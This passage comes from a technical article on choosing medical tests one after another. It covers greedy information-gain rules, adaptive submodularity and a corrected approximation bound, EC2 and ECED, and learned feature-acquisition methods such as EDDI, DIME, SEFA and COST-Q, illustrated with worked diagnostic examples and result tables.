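The last row is Zhuo and Nagarajan's own result. Their rule counts the diagnoses a test is expected to eliminate, regardless of their probabilities. This matters because a single diagnosis with a probability of one in a million raises 4 ln(1/p_min) to 55, even if there are only three diagnoses.

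None of the listed rules divides expected information gain by cost. The third row covers expected information gain when all tests cost the same. When costs differ, gain per cost is a different rule from generalised binary search, and the guarantee for generalised binary search does not apply to it.

Szyfelbein's method looks for the cheapest group of tests that would split the diagnoses into sets of at most half the original number. It orders tests from that group until at most half the diagnoses remain, then repeats with a new group. The optimal policy must contain such a group, because following its most common branch eventually leaves half the diagnoses or fewer. Each round therefore costs at most a fixed multiple of the optimum, and there are roughly log₂ n rounds for n diagnoses. When the diagnoses are equally likely, the average cost is at most 7.3 log₂ n times the optimum, and the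 worst-case cost is at most 3.65 log₂ n times the optimum. Most of the size of these constants comes from using a nearly cheapest group, because finding the cheapest one is computationally hard.

### Adaptive submodularity

Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause gave a general explanation for such guarantees in *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010). A score that measures progress towards a diagnosis is adaptively submodular if the expected gain from any given test never rises as results come in.

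In an example with four equally likely diagnoses, numbered 1 to 4, test F flags diagnoses 1 and 2, and test G flags only diagnosis 1. Before any test, G is expected to rule out 0.375 of the probability. After a positive F, only diagnoses 1 and 2 remain, and G rules out 0.25 of the original probability whatever its result. After a negative F, G rules out nothing. G's expected gain falls in both cases, as the definition requires.

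EIG does not have this property, even for tests without errors. G has an EIG of 0.811 bits at the start but 1 bit after a positive F. Binary search differs because it measures the probability ruled out on the original scale, on which only half the probability is left after F.

The property always holds for binary search. Let M be the total probability of the diagnoses not yet ruled out, and s(r) the share of M belonging to diagnoses that give result r. The test is expected to rule out M × (1 − Σ s(r)²). Adding a little probability to the diagnoses with result r changes this amount at a rate of (1 − s(r))² plus the squares of the other shares, which is never negative. Ruling out diagnoses removes probability, so it cannot raise the amount.

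The property limits how much more a greedy rule can cost than the optimal policy. Let Q be the score at which the diagnosis is settled, η the smallest amount by which the score can fall short of Q, and C the cost of the optimal policy. At any point, a doctor could start the optimal policy from the beginning and settle the diagnosis for C. No test gains more later than it would now, so some test available now must close at least 1/C of the remaining gap to Q per dollar. A doctor who always picks the best test per dollar therefore shrinks the gap to about Q × e^(−t/C) after t dollars. A gap below η must be zero, so the diagnosis is settled after about C × ln(Q/η) dollars.

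This argument holds when every test's contribution is known in advance. When results are uncertain, C is an average over patients, and the patients still undiagnosed after many tests may be the ones for whom even the optimal policy is expensive.

### The proof that failed and the bound that replaced it

Golovin and Krause originally claimed that the total cost of testing under the greedy rule is at most 1 + ln(Q/η) times the optimum. In 2017, Nan and Saligrama pointed out a flaw in the proof, and Golovin and Krause replaced the bound with its square, (1 + ln(Q/η))². *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni, 2019) proved a bound with a single logarithm, but the quantity inside the logarithm also grows with the number of tests.

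Harris and Nagarajan (2024), in *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover*, then showed that both of Golovin and Krause's bounds are false. In their example, the aim is to get one positive result. Four hidden signs are each present independently with probability 0.278. Test a detects signs 1 and 2, b detects 3 and 4, and c detects 1 and 3, and each costs 1. Test d is always positive and costs 3.60. The best policy does a, then b, then d, stopping at the first positive, and costs 2.50 on average. The first three tests tie at the start, so the greedy rule may begin with c, and a slight change in prices would make it do so. If c is negative, the rule may need both a and b to check signs 2 and 4, which raises its average cost to 2.88, 15 percent above the optimum. The score is 1 after a positive result and 0 before it, so Q/η is 1 and its logarithm is zero.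 Both bounds therefore imply that the greedy rule is optimal here. A computer search found a larger example in which the greedy rule costs 30 percent more than the optimum.

The bound that now stands is from Al-Thani, Cui and Nagarajan (2022), in *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover*:

expected cost of greedy policy ≤ 4 × (1 + ln(Q/η)) × expected cost of optimal policy

Their proof avoids the problem with averages by comparing how long the two policies run. Let G(t) be the probability that the greedy policy is still running after t dollars, and O(t) the same for the optimal policy. The area under each curve is that policy's expected cost. Write L for 1 + ln(Q/η), and let s(t) be the expected share of the remaining gap that the greedy policy closes per dollar at time t. Al-Thani and colleagues show that the total of s(t) from any time i onwards is at most L × G(i). They also use adaptive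 submodularity to show that

s(t) ≥ (2L / t) × (G(t) − O(t / 2L))

Combining the two inequalities and adding up over all times i gives

L × greedy cost ≥ 2L × (greedy cost − 2L × optimal cost)

which rearranges to the bound. The factor of 4 may not be the smallest possible, but the logarithm has to stay, because the problem includes others for which no fast method can do better.

For binary search with equally likely diagnoses, Q is 1 and η is 1/n, so the bound is 4(1 + ln n), as in the second row of the table. Golovin, Krause and Ray had used the flawed theorem to state a tighter limit, ln(1/p_min) + 1, for any probabilities. Harris and Nagarajan's example shows that the theorem does not prove this limit, but it doesn't show that the limit is wrong for binary search, because the example is not a diagnosis problem.

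### Diagnoses that share a treatment

A doctor often needs to know only which treatment to give, and several conditions may have the same treatment. Golovin and colleagues showed that greedy rules that work for finding the exact condition can do very badly when the goal is only to choose a treatment.

In their first example there are n equally likely conditions. The first n − 1 call for one treatment and the last calls for another. Each condition has its own test, which is positive only if the patient has that condition, and all the tests cost the same. The test for the last condition is enough to determine the treatment. But every test separates one condition from the other n − 1, so binary search ranks all the tests equally. If it breaks the tie by taking the tests in order, it needs about n/2 tests on average, which is about 50 times the optimum with 100 conditions.

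Computing the EIG about the treatment instead of the condition fixes the first example. With 100 conditions, the right test then scores 0.081 bits and each of the others about 0.0001, so the greedy rule picks the right one. The same change fails in the second example, which comes from an appendix to the same paper.

Suppose there are m = 2^q diseases, each of which occurs in two forms, 0 and 1. All n = 2m combinations are equally likely, and the doctor needs to know only the disease. The diseases are numbered in binary, with q digits each. Every test costs the same, and there are four kinds:

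- The form test shows whether the patient has form 0 or form 1.
- Digit test k, for each k from 1 to q, is positive if the kth digit of the disease's number equals the form.
- Each single-disease test is positive for one disease, in either form.
- Blank tests always come out negative.

A good policy starts with the form test. Each digit test then reveals one digit of the disease's number, so the doctor knows the disease after q + 1 tests.

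A doctor who ranks tests by EIG about the disease never starts this way. The form test has an EIG of zero because both forms are equally common in every disease. The digit tests also have an EIG of zero because, for any disease, each is positive in exactly one of the two forms. The single-disease tests score a little above zero, so the doctor orders one. A negative result rules out both forms of that disease and leaves the rest as they were. The form test and digit tests therefore still score zero, and the doctor continues testing for the diseases one by one.

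| Diseases | Tests needed with the form test first | EIG of a single-disease test at the start (bits) | Average number of tests under greedy EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0.544 | 4.4 |
| 64 | 7 | 0.116 | 32.5 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 0.011 | 512.5 |

In general, the greedy rule's cost is at least n / (4 log₂ n) times the optimum. The same bound holds for one-step decision value and for every other greedy rule that scores a test only by how it would change the probabilities of the diseases. The blank tests extend the result to all such rules. If a rule gave the single-disease tests no value, it would choose at random among tests that seem worthless, and since there are infinitely many blank ones, it would never reach the form test.

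This happens because some tests provide little or no information alone but a lot together. The form test and one digit test each provide zero bits about the disease, but together they provide one bit. A milder version is common in medicine. The day of a patient's menstrual cycle provides little information about whether she has a hormone disorder, but a doctor needs it to interpret a hormone level. A question that only shows which other test to order scores zero for the same reason.

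Binary search, which failed on the first example, does well here. The form test and the digit tests each split the 2m combinations in half, so binary search picks them and finishes in q + 1 tests. Its criterion rewards learning the form, while EIG about the disease does not. In the first example, binary search wasted tests because its criterion also rewarded distinguishing between conditions that have the same treatment.

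### EC2: counting the pairs still to be separated

Golovin and colleagues designed a rule called equivalence class edge cutting (EC2), which gives a test credit for partial progress toward choosing a treatment. It draws a line between every two conditions that call for different treatments, weighted by the product of their probabilities. A result that rules out a condition cuts all the lines attached to it. EC2 chooses the test with the highest expected weight cut per dollar, and stops when no lines are left, because all the remaining conditions then have the same treatment.

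For example, suppose four conditions are equally likely. Conditions 1 and 2 call for drug X, and conditions 3 and 4 call for drug Y. The four lines, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3 and 2–4, each have a weight of 1/16. Three tests are available at equal cost. Test U is positive for conditions 1 and 3, V for conditions 1 and 4, and W for condition 1 only.

| First test | Result | Conditions left | Lines left | Expected lines cut | EIG about the drug (bits) |
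|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | Positive | 1, 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| U | Negative | 2, 4 | 1 | | |
| W | Positive | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.311 |
| W | Negative | 2, 3, 4 | 2 | | |

V has the same scores as U, so EC2 starts with one of them and cuts the last line with the other, for a total of two tests. Greedy EIG starts with W, which is enough a quarter of the time. Otherwise the doctor also needs U or V, and often both, so the average is 2.25 tests.

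The weight cut is adaptively submodular, so the general theorem applies. The total weight Q is at most 1, and the lightest line weighs at least p_min². Golovin and colleagues used the flawed theorem to derive a limit of 2 ln(1/p_min) + 1 times the optimal cost. With the same values, the bound of Al-Thani and colleagues is 4 × (1 + 2 ln(1/p_min)). These limits are loose. For the four conditions, the newer theorem allows a cost up to 9.5 times the optimum, although EC2 finds the optimal policy.

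EC2 can also deal with tests that make errors. It treats every possible combination of results as a separate condition, and groups the combinations by the treatment the doctor would choose after seeing all the results. With blood test A and biopsy B, at a prior of 0.20 and a treatment threshold of 0.60, the doctor should treat only if both are positive. The four combinations have these probabilities:

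| A | B | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 0.16 | Treat |
| Positive | Negative | 0.16 | Do not treat |
| Negative | Positive | 0.07 | Do not treat |
| Negative | Negative | 0.61 | Do not treat |

Lines run from the first row to each of the others, with a total weight of 0.134. Test A is expected to cut 0.126 of that weight and test B 0.132, but A costs 20 dollars and B costs 400, so A is expected to cut about 19 times as much weight per dollar. If A is negative, no lines remain and the doctor stops. If A is positive, one line remains and the doctor orders the biopsy. This is the best policy, worth 412 dollars per patient, and choosing tests by one-step decision value did not find it.

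However, EC2 always selects tests to reach the decision that the full set of results would lead to. If the biopsy cost 10,000 dollars, EC2 would still select it after every positive A, although the biopsy would no longer be worth its price. The number of possible combinations of results also doubles with each additional two-result test, so 20 tests produce about a million.

Some conditions respond to more than one treatment. *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making* (Javdani, Chen and colleagues, 2014) extended EC2 to this case by replacing the lines with sets of k conditions that have no suitable treatment in common. If no condition has more than two suitable treatments, k is at most 3. The paper's limit, k ln(1/p_min) + 1, also relied on the flawed theorem. With the corrected theorem, it becomes 4 × (1 + k ln(1/p_min)).

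### What happened in the experiments

Golovin and colleagues tested a faster approximation, called EffECXtive, on a problem from economics: finding out which of four theories describes how a person chooses between lotteries, by offering that person pairs of lotteries. In 1,000 simulated cases with noisy answers, EffECXtive identified the theory more accurately than greedy EIG for the same number of questions. Greedy EIG did better than random questions, while binary search and one-step decision value did worse. When each theory's parameters were also uncertain, EIG did slightly better than EffECXtive. Golovin and colleagues also used EffECXtive to put 30 questions to each of 11 people, and seven of them behaved most like someone who maximises the average payoff.

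EffECXtive scores a test by the expected fall in the Gini index, 1 − Σ p². This score depends only on the probabilities of the theories, so EffECXtive fails on the example with the form test, just as EIG does. The guarantee for EC2 therefore does not extend to EffECXtive, the version that Golovin and colleagues tried out.

### Tests that are both noisy and correlated

Chen, Hassani and Krause (2016), in *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests*, developed a version of EC2 that does not list every combination of results. In their medical example, test results are independent among patients with the same condition, but not among patients who need the same treatment, since those patients may have different conditions. The noise is persistent, so repeating a test that gave a wrong result gives the same wrong result. They report that greedy EIG is itself nearly optimal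 if results are independent among patients who share the answer the doctor is looking for.

A noisy result rules nothing out, so it should reduce the weight of a line between two conditions, not remove the line. The natural way is to multiply the weight by the probability of the result under each of the two conditions. But this favors noisy tests, because a coin toss multiplies every weight by 0.5 × 0.5 and so seems to remove three quarters of the total. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a coin toss scores 0.18 and a test without errors scores only 0.112.

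Their method, ECED (equivalence class edge discounting), gives each condition a factor equal to the probability of the observed result divided by the probability of the most likely result for that condition. The factor is 1 when the observed result is the most likely one. Suppose test U in the four-condition example is right only 80 percent of the time. After a positive result, conditions 1 and 3 keep a factor of 1, and conditions 2 and 4 get 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying the factors at the two ends of each line and adding the products leaves 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 1.56 lines out of four. U therefore removes 2.44 lines, compared with 3 if it made no errors. A coin toss removes no lines, and ECED also subtracts a correction so that a test that comes up positive 90 percent of the time for everyone scores zero too.

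Chen and colleagues prove that ECED reaches a chosen error rate δ with a number of tests of the order of

(k / c) × (log(kn/δ) × log(n/δ))²

where n is the number of conditions and k is the largest number of tests that the optimal policy ever needs to reach an even lower error rate. The constant c is the smallest value of (1 − 2ε)² over the tests, where ε is a test's error rate. It is 0.36 for a test that is wrong 20 percent of the time and falls to zero for a coin toss. The theorem requires tests with two results, equal prices and the same error rate for every condition. Blood test A satisfies the last requirement, because its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80, but tests R and S do not.

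ECED was tested on two nonmedical tasks. In simulations with six economic theories and about 16,000 possible questions, ECED and the natural method did about equally well. In the second task, learning a person's preferences from pairwise comparisons, ECED made fewer errors than all the other methods tested, including greedy EIG, and the natural method did poorly.

### Ordering a set of tests in advance

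When results take a day to arrive, a doctor may have to choose several tests at once. Krause and Guestrin (2005) show in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* that if all tests cost the same and the doctor can order L of them, repeatedly adding the test with the largest extra EIG yields at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the EIG of the best possible set of L tests. No fast (polynomial-time) method can guarantee a larger share unless P = NP.

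The condition is that the tests err independently of one another once the patient's true state is known. The information in a set of tests then has diminishing returns, for the same reason that each repeat of test R added less than the run before. Adding the best set of L tests to the current selection therefore gains at most L times as much as adding the best single test, so each step closes at least 1/L of the remaining gap to the best set. After L steps, at most (1 − 1/L)^L of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e.

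Krause and Guestrin show with a small example that the condition matters. X and Y are independent coin tosses, and Z records whether they differ. Neither X nor Y alone gives any information about Z, but together they determine it. The example of diseases with two forms has the same problem on a larger scale. With 1,024 diseases and 11 tests to order in advance, the form test and the ten digit tests provide all 10 bits about the disease. Greedy EIG selects 11 single-disease tests, which provide 0.12 bits. The condition holds if the doctor instead scores tests by their information about the disease and its form together, because the two together determine every result.

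The guarantee covers only information, measured in bits, and it compares the chosen set with other sets of tests ordered in advance, not with policies that adapt to results. It can also be used to evaluate a set chosen some other way. If the greedy set provides 0.50 bits and a hospital's usual panel provides 0.40, the usual panel has at least 0.8 × 63 = 51 percent of the information in the best panel of that size. In an experiment with temperature sensors in a building, five sensors chosen by EIG gave better predictions of the temperature in different areas than 20 sensors chosen because their own readings were the hardest to predict.

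When prices differ and the budget is fixed, choosing by gain per cost alone can be arbitrarily bad, as in the example where a 400-dollar budget went to blood test A instead of the biopsy. Krause and Guestrin describe two repairs. The first starts with every affordable set of three tests, adds to each by gain per cost while the budget allows, and keeps the best result, or a smaller set if one does better. This restores the 63 percent guarantee, but the number of calculations grows with the fifth power of the number of tests, reaching about three million for 20 tests. The second compares the set chosen by gain per cost with the best single affordable test and keeps the better one. It takes about 400 calculations for 20 tests, and they proved that it yields at least 32 percent of the best affordable information.

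The exact guarantee of this simpler repair remained unknown for decades. Laurence Wolsey gave a lower bound of 0.358 in 1982, and others later stated 0.393. *Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization* (2026) shows that the exact worst case is about 0.429. A refinement that also tries adding one last test to each partial selection raises the guarantee to one half.

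## Estimating information gain from patient records, 2019 to 2026

All the rules and guarantees above need the probability of every possible test result, given what the doctor already knows about the patient. Nobody has written those probabilities down. If 20 tests can each be positive, negative or not yet done, there are about 3.5 billion possible states of knowledge, and each needs its own probability for every remaining test.

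In *A Bayesian Approach for Medical Inquiry and Disease Inference in Automated Differential Diagnosis*, Guan and Baral (2022) start from a table of how often each disease causes each symptom, such as 0.35 for back pain in abdominal aortic aneurysm. They make the traditional simplifying assumptions that each patient has exactly one disease and that symptoms are independent among patients with the same disease. They then use Bayes' rule to compute the EIG of every question, with no training. The method beat the previous best results on two sets of simulated patients, which fit its assumptions by design. On two sets of real online consultations, with only four and five diseases, it performed about as well as competing methods.

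Such tables rarely exist for combinations of laboratory values, images and history. Recent methods for feature acquisition therefore usually estimate the probabilities, or the EIG itself, from past patients' records.

### Simulating the missing results

*Learning to Maximize Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection* (2023) describes how to estimate EIG by simulation. A program draws many plausible results for a test, given the patient's findings so far, and predicts the diagnosis after each one. Drawing plausible results is the hard part. The average KL divergence of the predictions from their mean estimates the EIG. For blood test A at a prior of 0.20, this average would come close to the 0.182 bits calculated earlier.

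Ma, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2018) built a simulator for this purpose in *EDDI*, presented at a conference in 2019. The simulator uses two neural networks, which are formulas with many adjustable numbers that a computer fits to data. The first condenses whatever results a patient has into a short code, together with the uncertainty about that code. The second generates any test result from the code. The model treats results as independent once the code is known. This is a weaker assumption than the one behind the symptom table, that results are independent once the diagnosis is known.

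EDDI is trained to assign high probability to the results in each past patient's record, with a penalty for codes that stray far from a standard distribution. Training uses only the known results, so EDDI can learn from records with gaps.

EDDI scores a test by measuring how far its simulated results move the code, then subtracting how far they would still move it if the diagnosis were known. The difference is the information the test gives about the diagnosis. This is similar to the subtraction used earlier to find the EIG of blood test A.

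Ma and colleagues tested EDDI on 21,139 intensive-care patients to predict who would die. They ranked 12 combinations of model and selection rule by prediction error on each patient. With the best model, EDDI had an average rank of 4.39, compared with 5.39 for a fixed order for everyone and 6.18 for a random order (lower is better). In a national health survey, the corresponding ranks were 4.80, 5.17 and 5.30. Ranks reflect how often a method did better but not by how much. Every measurement also counted the same, whatever its price.

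*Distribution Guided Active Feature Acquisition* (Li and Oliva, 2024) describes ACFlow, a successor to EDDI. ACFlow can calculate the exact probability of any set of results given any others, whereas EDDI has to approximate it. ACFlow is trained to maximize the log probability of the hidden results given the visible ones, plus the log probability of the diagnosis.

Both systems have to model every detail of a test result, including those irrelevant to the diagnosis. *Stochastic Encodings for Active Feature Acquisition* (Norcliffe, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared them with other methods on two cancer datasets, and both were less accurate than an ordinary predictor that received the measurements in random order. Part of the reason is that EDDI, besides choosing tests poorly, predicts diagnoses poorly, because its training target rewards accurate diagnosis only indirectly.

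### Predicting the gain directly

A program can avoid simulation by learning to choose the next test directly. The 2023 method trains one network to predict the diagnosis from any subset of results, and a second to pick the next test so that the prediction after it is as good as possible. The method doesn't give a score for each test, so a doctor can't divide the score by cost or use it to decide when to stop testing.

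Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023), in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, kept the predictor and trained the second network to output the EIG of each remaining test. Their method, DIME, hides some of a past patient's results, predicts the diagnosis, reveals one more result and predicts again. The second network's training target is the fall in the loss, log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the predictor gave the true diagnosis.

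For blood test A, with a prior of 0.20 and an exact predictor, 1,000 past patients would provide these targets:

| Patients | Status | Result of A | Probability given to the truth | Fall in loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | Ill | Positive | 0.20, then 0.50 | 1.322 |
| 40 | Ill | Negative | 0.20, then 0.059 | −1.766 |
| 160 | Healthy | Positive | 0.80, then 0.50 | −0.678 |
| 640 | Healthy | Negative | 0.80, then 0.941 | 0.234 |

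The average is 0.182 bits, which is the EIG of test A. The two match in general because, as in Bernardo's argument, the average loss of an exact predictor is the entropy of the diagnosis, so the average fall in loss is the expected fall in entropy. A network trained to minimise its squared error learns to output the average of its targets. Gadgil and colleagues prove that the second network therefore outputs the exact EIG if both networks are flexible enough and training succeeds completely.

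Real predictors are not exact. Suppose the predictor makes the earlier doctor's mistake with a positive A and moves to 0.70 instead of 0.50. The EIG formulas then give a figure that is too high, while the average fall in loss, 0.142 bits, is too low because the predictor's overconfidence adds to the loss whenever a patient with a positive result turns out to be healthy. The fall in loss can also be too high. If the predictor is badly wrong before the test, almost any result improves it, so the fall in loss overstates how informative the test is.

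When tests have different prices, DIME picks the one with the highest EIG per unit of cost. Gadgil and colleagues took this ratio from work on adaptive submodularity, but acknowledge that the guarantee from that work does not apply because EIG is not adaptive submodular. Testing can end when the budget runs out, when the entropy of the diagnosis falls below a limit, or when no test offers more than a chosen number of bits per unit of cost. That last number is the exchange rate k from the earlier comparison of dividing by cost and subtracting it.

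They also prove that the best policy that keeps to a budget on average does at least as well as the best policy that keeps to it for every patient. If no test will settle one patient's diagnosis, the doctor should stop early and spend the money on another patient. This result favours the third rule, which did better than a fixed budget in their experiments. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that a user can switch among the three rules without retraining the network that estimates the gain.

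Gadgil and colleagues tested DIME with unequal test costs on predicting which emergency patients would need a breathing tube and on predicting the onset of dementia. A physician estimated the relative costs for the first problem, and the costs for the second were seconds of testing time. At the same total cost, DIME predicted both much better than EDDI and a reinforcement-learning method did, and better than a version that ignored costs. A version that used costs only after training did about as poorly as the one that ignored them on the breathing-tube problem, and only slightly better on the dementia problem. This is surprising because a test's EIG does not depend on its cost. The likely reason is that the network is trained mainly on the sequences of tests its current rule selects, so the costs determine where its estimates are accurate.

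The ratio has since become standard. In *AFABench* (2025), a benchmark for feature acquisition, every method that looks one step ahead chooses the next measurement by its estimated EIG divided by its cost.

### One model for many sets of records

DIME must be trained again for each disease and each set of records, and a small hospital may have too few patients for that. Kobayashi, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-To-Measure*, train a single model in advance on thousands of artificial problems. At the hospital, the model takes as input a table of past patients, with their test results, missing values and diagnoses, and what is known about the new patient. It predicts the diagnosis and selects the next test without further training. Methods that learn from their input in this way are called in-context.

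The model is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. During training, it receives the first m cases of an artificial problem and must select a test and make a prediction for case m + 1, for every m up to the size of the table. Training minimizes the logarithmic loss of the prediction made after the selected test, as in the 2023 method. Kobayashi and colleagues prove that a model with the lowest possible loss selects the test with the highest EIG among those in the record.

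They built many of the training problems from real measurements with invented diagnoses, then evaluated the model on real diagnoses. On intensive-care, cancer and physics data, its predictions generally had lower loss than those of DIME, the 2023 method and a reinforcement-learning method, each trained separately for the task. The advantage was largest when there were few past cases or many missing measurements. A version trained on wholly invented data did better than random selection on real records, but still needed further training. Every measurement cost the same in these experiments, so they do not test gain per cost.

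### When one result says where to look

Better estimates of EIG don't fix the faults of the greedy rule. Norcliffe and colleagues show this with the indicator problem. A patient has d hidden yes-or-no features, each equally likely to be yes or no, and an indicator that takes a value from 1 to d at random. The diagnosis is the value of the feature that the indicator names. The best plan takes two measurements, first the indicator and then the feature it names.

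Greedy EIG starts elsewhere. Before any feature is known, learning that the indicator names feature 3 leaves the diagnosis as likely to be yes as no, so the indicator has an EIG of zero. An ordinary feature does slightly better. If feature 1 is "no", the diagnosis is "no" for certain when the indicator names feature 1, which has probability 1/d, and with probability 0.50 otherwise. In total,

p(no) = 1/d + (d − 1)/d × 1/2 = (d + 1) / 2d

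This is above 0.50, so the entropy falls and the EIG is positive. With four features the probability is 0.625 and the EIG is 0.046 bits.

After one ordinary feature, the indicator becomes useful because it may name the feature already measured. With four features it now scores 0.204 bits, against 0.049 for another ordinary feature, so the rule reads it second. With probability 1/d the first feature was the right one and the rule has finished in two measurements. Otherwise it needs a third, and the average is

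2 × 1/d + 3 × (d − 1)/d = 3 − 1/d

The proof also applies to any rule that scores a measurement only by its own joint probabilities with the diagnosis. Such a rule will not choose the indicator first, because the indicator and the diagnosis are independent at the start. Li and Oliva had already used a similar "guiding" feature to argue for adaptive testing, since a fixed set of measurements would have to include every one the feature might point to.

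The greedy rule loses at most one measurement here, whereas its loss is unbounded in the 2010 counterexamples. A stopping rule can make the loss much larger. With 100 features, an ordinary feature scores 0.00007 bits at the start, so a doctor who stops when no test provides enough bits per dollar would probably order nothing, although two measurements would settle the diagnosis.

Norcliffe and colleagues also show that the problem would be solved by calculating each measurement's EIG as if the doctor already knew all the others, then averaging over the values the others could take. With four features, an ordinary one then scores 0.25 bits, because it matters only if the indicator points to it. The indicator scores 0.78 bits, and it ranks first whenever there are at least three features. In practice, this average covers too many combinations to compute. Also, if two tests always give the same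 result, neither adds anything once the other is known, so both score zero however informative they are.

### Low entropy without a likely diagnosis

Norcliffe and colleagues' second objection applies even when only one more test is possible. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 for three diagnoses have an entropy of 1 bit, while 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15 have 1.18 bits. The first set is less uncertain by this measure, even though the second has one diagnosis that is clearly the most likely.

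They construct a case in which this changes the choice of test. Three diagnoses are equally likely, and two measurements are available. The first always makes one diagnosis improbable, leaving probabilities of 0.033, 0.483 and 0.483. The second always makes one diagnosis likely, leaving 0.699, 0.150 and 0.150. The first has an EIG of 0.407 bits and the second 0.402, so the greedy rule chooses the first. The doctor's best guess is then right 48 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent after the second.

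Whether this is a mistake depends on what the doctor will do next. If each diagnosis has its own treatment and all errors are equally bad, the second measurement is better. If one of the three is a cancer that the doctor must rule out before sending the patient home, a test that can reduce its probability to 0.033 may be more useful. DeGroot's point that the measure of uncertainty should depend on how the knowledge will be used applies to both cases. Switching to the probability of the most likely diagnosis brings back the problem in Gorry's program, which stopped early because no single test could change which diagnosis was most likely.

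### SEFA

Norcliffe and colleagues' own method, SEFA (Stochastic Encodings for Feature Acquisition), does not use EIG. It converts each test result into its own short code. For a test not yet done, the code is random and represents the results the test might give. A second network predicts the diagnosis from all the codes together. Training minimizes the logarithmic loss of that prediction plus a penalty on how much the codes reveal about the results, which encourages the network to discard irrelevant detail.

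To choose a test, SEFA draws 200 sets of codes. In each set it measures how sensitive the predicted probability of each diagnosis is to each test's code, and converts the sensitivities to shares that add up to one. It averages the shares over the draws and weights them by the current probabilities of the diagnoses. Drawing codes for all the tests lets the indicator get credit, because in each draw its value determines which other code matters. The weighting makes the diagnoses that are still likely count more, although it has no effect when there are only two possible diagnoses.

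On an artificial task with 11 measurements, five of them relevant to any one case, SEFA needed an average of 5.08 measurements to find all five, compared with 5.67 for DIME and 9.79 for EDDI. DIME usually began with the measurement that was most informative on its own, while SEFA began with the one that showed which others were relevant.

The cancer data came from two collections. In METABRIC the task was to identify the subtype of a breast cancer from the activity of 12 genes, and in The Cancer Genome Atlas it was to name the location of a tumour, out of 17, from chemical marks on DNA at 21 genes. Accuracy, averaged over all the steps from the first measurement to the last, was as follows:

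| Method | Breast cancer subtype | Tumour location |
|---|---|---|
| EDDI | 0.563 | 0.634 |
| Random order | 0.647 | 0.753 |
| DIME | 0.670 | 0.805 |
| One fixed order for everyone | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.706 | 0.838 |

SEFA did about as well as reinforcement learning on the first task and better than every other method on the second. DIME did worse than a fixed order on the first task and barely better on the second. Among the methods that simulate results, the best used a separate network to predict the diagnosis. It scored 0.690 and 0.800 on the two tasks, barely above the fixed order on both. The first test set had only 191 patients, so small differences there are weak evidence. The choice of measurements also matters less in these tasks than in a clinic, because a laboratory can usually measure many genes in one sample. Gorry's bone-tumour findings had the same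 limitation, because they all came from a single X-ray.

SEFA can choose among separate diagnoses but can't predict a quantity, and its many random draws use more memory than reinforcement learning does. The proof for the indicator problem applies to the impractical average, not to SEFA. SEFA also treats all measurements as equally expensive. One could divide its scores by cost, but the scores are shares that always add up to one, so they don't shrink as the diagnosis becomes clear and don't indicate when to stop testing.

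### Tests that appear only because a doctor ordered them

All of these methods learn from records, and a record contains a biopsy result only if a doctor ordered a biopsy. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients have lost weight, and 60 percent of those 200 have the disease. Of the other 800, 10 percent have it, so 20 percent of all the patients do. Doctors order the biopsy for 90 percent of the patients who have lost weight and 10 percent of the others.

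Of the 260 patients with a biopsy result, 116 (45 percent) are ill. A program that uses these patients to estimate the biopsy's EIG for a new patient whose weight history is still unknown gets 0.707 bits instead of the correct 0.492. The error disappears once the new patient's weight loss is entered, because 60 percent of the patients who have lost weight are ill whether or not they had a biopsy.

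Kobayashi and colleagues state the conditions under which an EIG estimated only from patients who had a test is correct for all patients. The doctor's decision to order the test must depend only on findings that the program also has. Ordering the test must not affect the diagnosis. Every kind of patient must also have had some chance of getting the test. The first condition is doubtful because it cannot be checked from the records. A doctor may order a biopsy because a patient looks unwell and never record that reason.

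When the records show why doctors ordered each biopsy, a program can correct for those reasons by weighting the patients. Each biopsied patient with weight loss counts as 1/0.9 = 1.11 patients, and each one without it counts as 1/0.1 = 10. The weighted group then has 1,000 patients, of whom 200 are ill, as it should. Weighting makes the estimates noisier, since eight ill patients now stand for 80. It would not work if doctors had never ordered a biopsy for someone without weight loss, because there would be no results from such patients to weight.

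Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning*, combine weighting with a second safeguard. Instead of dividing information gain by cost, their method, COST-Q, adds the cost of the tests to the prediction loss and looks for the policy with the smallest total. It works backwards from the last decision, as Gorry's exact method did. At that decision, if the loss is logarithmic and the predictor exact, the expected benefit of a test is its EIG minus its cost.

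The fall in loss is hard to estimate for patients who never had the test. COST-Q first predicts it for every patient with a model. For patients who had the test, it then adds the model's error, divided by the probability that a doctor would order the test for such a patient. Suppose the model predicts a fall of 0.30, the true average is 0.50 and doctors order the test for half of these patients. Untested patients count as 0.30 and tested patients count on average as 0.30 + 0.20/0.5 = 0.70, so the overall average is 0.50, which is correct. If the model's prediction is right but the ordering probability is wrong, the model's errors average zero and the overall average is still correct. The method is called doubly robust because only one of the two estimates has to be right.

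Zhou and colleagues applied COST-Q to 743 men who had a prostate biopsy in a trial, 151 of whom had a high-grade cancer. The program started from a risk score based on routine findings and could order a blood test, a urine test or both before a decision about biopsy. Results on 222 men held back from training, in units of prediction loss (lower is better):

| Policy | Prediction loss | Average cost of tests | Total |
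|---|---|---|---|
| COST-Q | 0.3925 | 0.0287 | 0.4212 |
| Both tests for everyone | 0.3924 | 0.0360 | 0.4284 |
| Policy learned only from complete records | 0.4323 | 0.0270 | 0.4593 |
| No further tests | 0.4704 | 0 | 0.4704 |

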